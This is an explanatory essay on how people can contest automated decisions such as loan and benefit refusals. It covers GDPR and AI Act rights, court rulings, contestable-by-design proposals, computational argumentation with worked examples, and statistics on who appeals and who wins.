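Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), describe a contest procedure that Henrietta Lyons and colleagues worked out in 2021. It runs from the decision, through notice and explanation, to a review. Beforehand, the organization has to settle what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review they get. With two steps added at the end, the procedure would work like this for the loan:

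1. Notice. The bank tells her that it has refused the loan, that it relied on an automated score, and how and until when she can contest the refusal.
2. Reasons. "Your credit history" gives her nothing to dispute. "Two missed payments in March and April on a card ending in 4417, without which you would have scored 545" does.
3. Facts. She writes that she has never had such a card. Hirsbrunner and colleagues hold that the burden of proof should fall on whoever operates the system, so the agency has to show that the card is hers. She would struggle to prove that it isn't.
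4. Review. A loan officer examines her objection. The officer has the power to grant the loan and enough time to call the agency, and looks at her evidence before the score, since reviewers tend to defer to a machine's output.
5. Answer. The agency can't link her to the card, so the officer grants the loan and tells her why. If the refusal had stood, the answer would have dealt with her point about the card and told her where she could appeal next.
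6. Correction. The agency separates the two files, then searches for other people whose files it merged in the same way. The bank reopens the refusals that relied on them.

After a successful appeal, an organization can easily leave the same error in other people's cases, because the complaint that exposed it has been resolved. From 2015 the Australian government used a method later known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It averaged people's annual income and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight. In March 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, found that such an average could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal the ruling, but it kept using the method on other people until late 2019. In 2020 it agreed to refund 470,000 debts.

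### The right to a human reviewer

In the EU, the main right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

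Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A bank would normally rely on one of these exceptions. A welfare office would normally rely on a law that authorizes automated decisions, which must contain its own suitable safeguards. Someone refused a benefit may therefore have different rights from someone refused a loan, and has to look in national law to find them.

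Courts have made it harder for the bank to argue that an employee's confirmation of the refusal kept the decision from being "solely" automated. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The boiler applicant could therefore invoke Article 22 against the agency, whatever the bank's employee did. In a case about Uber drivers the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the deactivation of some drivers' accounts as automated because the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic role.

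A right to contest a decision is of little use without the reasons for it, and Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the check had used and how. It could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, as in step 2 above, but giving the customer a complicated formula would not be. If a company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it has to submit the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to the information.

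Borrowers also have a newer right under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026. A consumer can obtain an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so the bank can't avoid this duty by having an employee confirm the score.

Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify digital law. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and would make it easier to call an automated decision necessary. Member states resisted, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, had apparently dropped the change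 to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The original wording of Article 22 therefore still applies.

### The AI Act and its delays

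The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count, including decisions on public benefits and assessments of creditworthiness. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that the Commission's draft guidelines classify systems by their intended purpose, regardless of human involvement.

| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
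|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest certain solely automated decisions | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Applies to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations must tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
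| AI Act, Article 86 | Organizations must explain certain decisions based on an Annex III system's output | Applies on paper since August 2, 2026 |

Article 14 requires that the people who use a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It gives the loan applicant no rights of her own.

*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent one, and it doesn't cover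 systems for critical infrastructure.

It isn't entirely clear when she can use this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it kept the general starting date of August 2, 2026, given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which doesn't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027.

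The amended transitional rule is a larger obstacle because it exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit-scoring system in use today, so Article 86 would not yet give the applicant an enforceable right. If her bank and the agency keep the same design after 2027, it might never give her one. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make their older systems comply. A court could read the provisions more generously, but for now the GDPR and the credit directive are much safer grounds for a complaint.

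### What the rights leave out

In the emergency department case, a doctor decided on the man's treatment, so Article 22 applies only if she did little more than sign what the model produced. Article 86 doesn't help him, because Annex III includes software for emergency triage but not diagnostic software, which the AI Act regulates as part of a medical device. If Article 22 doesn't apply, he would have to ask for his medical records, complain to the hospital, or sue.

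An explanation also doesn't oblige anyone to change the decision. If the bank tells the applicant exactly how the score contributed to its refusal, it has complied with Article 86, even if the score is wrong.

Article 22 lets her contest the outcome but leaves most of the procedure open. Hirsbrunner and colleagues use a distinction by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban between a contestation rule, which fixes details such as notice and deadlines in advance, and a contestation standard, which leaves them to whoever applies it. The GDPR gives organizations a month to respond, extendable to three, but doesn't specify what a reviewer must examine or when a decision must change. US law on credit reports is closer to a rule. If a consumer disputes an entry, the agency usually has 30 days to investigate and must delete whatever it can't verify. This requirement would have solved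 the applicant's problem without anyone having to judge how the score works.

A standard can cover cases that legislators did not foresee, such as an AI agent that turns down a tenant. But a standard favors organizations, because they write the procedure and most applicants never go to court over it. For common decisions with familiar errors, such as loans and benefits, a detailed rule seems better.

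### Designing for objections

Kars Alfrink and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers make AI systems "contestable by design", so that people can challenge them at every stage from the first business case to monitoring. Hirsbrunner and colleagues list the five features in the proposal: built-in safeguards against harmful behavior, interactive control over the system's decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders inspect the system. In the loan example, a safeguard might hold back any score based on a file that matches two addresses, and an inspection tool might let a consumer group test whether people with common names are refused loans more often.

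The framework also covers what organizations do, including quality checks after launch and oversight by third parties. One of its practices is "agonistic" development, in which developers treat disagreement among the people concerned as useful and let people express it. For example, a tenants' group could object to the use of rent arrears before the bank builds the system. Objecting this early can prevent thousands of appeals, but people would still need a way to appeal, since nobody at a design meeting would have known about this applicant's namesake.

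It is often unclear who should answer a complaint. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Kathryn, a patient with endometriosis whose hospital stopped giving her opioids. She later discovered that software had given her a high addiction-risk score because her sick dogs' prescriptions were listed under her name. The hospital used another company's software, and that company received data from pharmacies, other healthcare providers and the state, so each of them could refer her to somebody else.

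The researchers propose a "mediator agent", a chatbot that handles a complaint in three stages. First, it explains the decision and lets the user correct the facts behind it. Next, it arranges for people at the organization to reconsider the decision. Finally, it arranges a remedy, such as compensation or a promise to fix the software. When the chatbot lacks an answer, it finds the responsible person from a list of roles the organization provides. In their example, Kathryn says that the prescriptions are wrong, the chatbot connects her to a representative, and the hospital verifies the mistake and restarts her treatment.

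That run was a scripted demonstration, so it doesn't show that hospitals would cooperate. The organization also supplies the chatbot and its knowledge, and the chatbot could become one more barrier between the patient and someone with authority. The proposal guards against this by letting users ask for a human at any stage. The list of responsible people may be the part most worth copying, and a hospital could publish it without a chatbot.

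Joosten argues that software used in law enforcement must be open to questioning. The need is greatest there because a wrong output can deprive people of their liberty, and they can't choose another provider. In the British Post Office scandal, more than 900 people who ran local branches were convicted on the basis of faulty data from an accounting system called Horizon. Courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants had no access to the error records that would have provided that evidence. To question such software, a defendant needs access to its logs and records of its known faults, an expert who can test it, and a court that doesn't presume it works properly.

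EU law also gives people weaker protection when police process their personal data to investigate crime, because a separate directive applies instead of the GDPR. Where a law permits solely automated decisions, Article 11 of the directive requires at least a right to human intervention, but it doesn't mention a right to contest the decision.

### Attacking one reason

Disproving the reason given for a decision helps only if the decision depended on that reason. A language model asked to explain a refusal may give a plausible reason that played no part in the result.

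Computational argumentation avoids this by calculating the conclusion from the reasons. The software stores a set of arguments and records which ones attack which. In the basic version, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, an argument stands if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. Take three arguments about the loan:

- A: Refuse the loan, because the applicant missed two payments.
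- B: The payments belong to someone else. (This attacks A.)
- C: The card is registered at the applicant's address. (This attacks B.)

A stands by itself. If the applicant adds B, A falls. If the agency adds C, B falls and A stands again.

Real arguments are seldom all or nothing, so other versions give each one a starting strength between 0 and 1. When every argument has at most one attacker, a common method called DF-QuAD comes down to this rule:

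Final strength = starting strength × (1 − attacker's final strength)

Suppose A starts at 0.8, B at 0.9 and C at 0.8, and the bank refuses the loan if A ends at 0.5 or more.

| What has happened | C | B | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bank's reason is on record | | | 0.80 | Refuse |
| The applicant adds B | | 0.90 | 0.08 | Grant |
| The agency adds C | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.66 | Refuse |
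| The applicant shows that she moved in after the card was opened, and C drops to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.15 | Grant |

In the last row, the applicant contests a single claim about an address without needing to understand the scoring model. Anyone can check with a calculator why the result changed.

The outcome depends heavily on who sets the starting strengths. If the bank gave B only 0.3, because applicants often deny their debts, A would end at 0.56 and the bank would refuse the loan even though nobody had answered her objection. Dung's version has the opposite weakness. An unanswered denial always wins, so anyone could get a loan by disputing everything. A fair system therefore needs rules for how much weight each kind of evidence gets, and applicants should be able to contest those rules too.

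Gabriel Freedman and colleagues combined the method with language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, sometimes with further arguments about those, and rates the strength of each. A fixed formula then determines whether the claim is accepted. The researchers tested this on multi-step puzzles, medical exam questions, and claims about common misconceptions. The models were broadly as accurate as when they answered directly or reasoned step by step, so people could get an answer they can dispute without losing much accuracy. Freedman and colleagues also proved that with suitable formulas, a user who strengthens an argument against a claim can never make the claim stronger.

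This doesn't guarantee that a good objection changes the answer, because the objection may move the result in the right direction without moving it past the threshold. The tests measured accuracy on fixed questions, not whether a refused applicant could find the weak argument and attack it. A credit score comes from a statistical model, so a bank would have to use argumentation at the review stage, when the officer weighs the score against what the applicant has said.

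### Who appeals and who wins

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance and cover both human and automated decisions. According to the health policy organization KFF, private Medicare plans for older people fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. In the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reviewed.

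A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns a model that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the coverage denials that patients appeal are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

A reversal rate of 82% suggests that many people who didn't appeal would have won. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 82%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and appellants often supply a document that was missing.

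When few people appeal, increasing appeals can help more than improving reviews. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 200 people, 10% of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. Only 16 people get what they were due. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 20, while doubling appeals would raise it to 32.

People may not appeal because they don't know they can, can't follow the reasons, or have no time. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports on interviews about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. The researchers found that people's ability to contest a decision depends heavily on others, such as officials who deal with the public and third parties who can help. In a separate experiment on loan approvals, people regarded the process as fairer when they had explanations and a way to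 appeal. That is a reason to offer both, but a bank could also make its process seem fairer with an appeals form that almost never changes a decision. Publishing how often appeals reverse decisions would expose this.

The most serious objection to relying on appeals is that they burden the people least able to use them. Someone who has just lost a benefit may be ill, in debt or unable to read the letter. If such people appeal less often than others, appeals can make an unfair system worse. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor used computer models to value homes for property tax and tended to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. A 2017 Chicago Tribune investigation found that owners in wealthier areas appealed more often, and that appeals widened this disparity.

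This is an argument against relying only on people's complaints to check a system. Some remedies make complaining easier. The GDPR lets people authorize a nonprofit to act for them, and an office can include a working phone number and a half-completed form in the refusal letter. It can also keep paying benefits until the dispute is over, so that the claimant can afford to wait. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before ending someone's welfare payments.

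Other remedies don't require a complaint. An office could review a random sample of its refusals, including those of people who never objected, just as a hospital can follow up a random sample of the patients it sends home. Reviewers would have to call the applicants and ask about their files, because rereading the files alone would miss errors like the merged credit records, which look correct to everyone except the person they describe.
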